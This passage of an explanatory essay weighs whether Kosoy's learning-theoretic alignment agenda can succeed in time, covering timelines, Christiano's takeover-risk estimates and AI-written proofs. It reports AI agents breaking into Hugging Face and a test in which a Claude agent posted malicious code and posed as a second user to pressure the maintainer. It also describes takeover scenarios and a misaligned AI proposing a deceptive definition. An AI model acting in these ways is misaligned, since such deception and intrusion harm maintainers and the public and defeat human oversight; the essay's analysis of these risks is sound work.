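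A government could make up for a factor of 10 by buying more hardware or by limiting how much its rivals may use. Without such limits, a defence system that arrived three years late might have to stop an AI that was already far more capable. A slower system could therefore matter if governments restrained the faster ones, as the first step of Kosoy's plan proposes.

An algorithm that learned and planned quickly in rich environments would also make AI more capable for anyone who used it, and a careless developer could run it without the alignment protocol. Kosoy would like such results to come last, but that order doesn't remove the risk, because the protocol depends on the frugal prior, which would be one of those results.

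### Several decades or three years

In April 2023, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time. She wrote that most of the work remained, although she had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project. In December she told Petillo that AI capable of threatening humanity's existence was probably still "multiple decades" away, and that forecasts of ten years or less were a little extreme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had funded some of her early research, disagreed. After spending most of its history on mathematical theories of alignment, it had by then turned to public outreach and policy because it thought there was too little time to finish such a theory.

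Christiano's estimate is much shorter. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and an individual trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He told Patel that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The second figure is higher because an AI might have that power without using it.

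These numbers are one researcher's judgement, but recent events also count against Kosoy's 2023 estimate. She told Petillo then that obvious evidence of danger, such as AIs hacking computers or manipulating their operators, would appear only when it was almost too late. AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face. Christiano also described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent created a second identity and posed as a user to argue for the code. After these incidents, it is hard to expect decades of safety, though they don't show that three years is right.

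At its recent pace, the agenda is very unlikely to produce a usable system within three years. More than three years after Kosoy's 2023 overview, it still has neither a frugal prior nor a regret bound for physicalist agents. Kosoy has estimated that a fairly good theory of deep learning would more likely than not exist within a decade, which could still be too late on Christiano's timetable.

More people might speed up the work. The alignment researcher Nate Soares has argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme doesn't help much. Kosoy thinks her agenda is an exception because it has many well-defined problems that people can work on at the same time. In a later update she still named the shortage of competent researchers as the bottleneck.

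### What AI-written proofs change

The new researchers could be AIs. One later reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* preferred agendas that rely on automated research, but thought that future AI would be surprisingly well suited to Kosoy's problems. Another suggested that the large numbers of AI researchers expected in the future should work on exactly these problems. According to Patel, Christiano doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution.

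AI can already produce very long proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude could build on Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, and the theorem's statement had been fixed for centuries. The Unique Games Conjecture, which an AI proved in October 2026, had no earlier proof, but its statement was also fixed in advance.

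AI could also help with the last step of Kosoy's plan, in which engineers might formally verify the finished code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. But Claude's proofs are narrow in scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover particular entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks.

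Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that writing proofs is an ideal task for language models, because a small, reliable program rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. He expects the difficulty to move to the specification, where people must decide whether the property they proved is the one they cared about. A crash is easy to define, but nobody has a formal definition of an AI that pursues its user's values.

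The agenda includes both kinds of task. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in MDPs with credal sets is a precise question, and an AI might answer it soon. Kosoy has also written down several slightly different versions of the agency measure and asked whether they always give nearly the same score. An AI could prove that they do, or find a policy for which the scores differ substantially. In the second case, somebody would still have to decide which version is right, because a proof checker can't.

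The monotonicity principle, a problem known from the beginning, shows how slow this part can be. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts on the subject, dates the original theory to November 2021 and the revision to April 2025. For those three-plus years, the theory needed a better definition rather than a proof of a known statement.

Faster proofs would still help people choose definitions. Kosoy judges an assumption by the theory it leads to, including how rich and useful that theory is and how well it fits with other theories. If an AI could work out the consequences of a definition in a day, she could discard a bad one much sooner. AIs may also learn to propose good definitions, but people would have to judge them, and few can. According to Matolcsi, Kosoy thought in early 2023 that only three people in the world fully understood the original series of articles on infra-Bayesianism.

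Trust matters more for definitions than for proofs. Researchers can accept a checked proof from an AI they don't trust. But a misaligned AI could propose an agency measure that gives sensible answers in every case people think to test yet picks out the wrong values in the cases that matter.

AI mathematics therefore makes it more likely that the agenda's precisely stated problems will be solved within Christiano's three years, but it helps less with the frugal prior or the definition of regret for physicalist agents. Companies that train neural networks can use the same models to speed up their own research, so the models help the agenda catch up only if they speed up its theory more than the companies' research.
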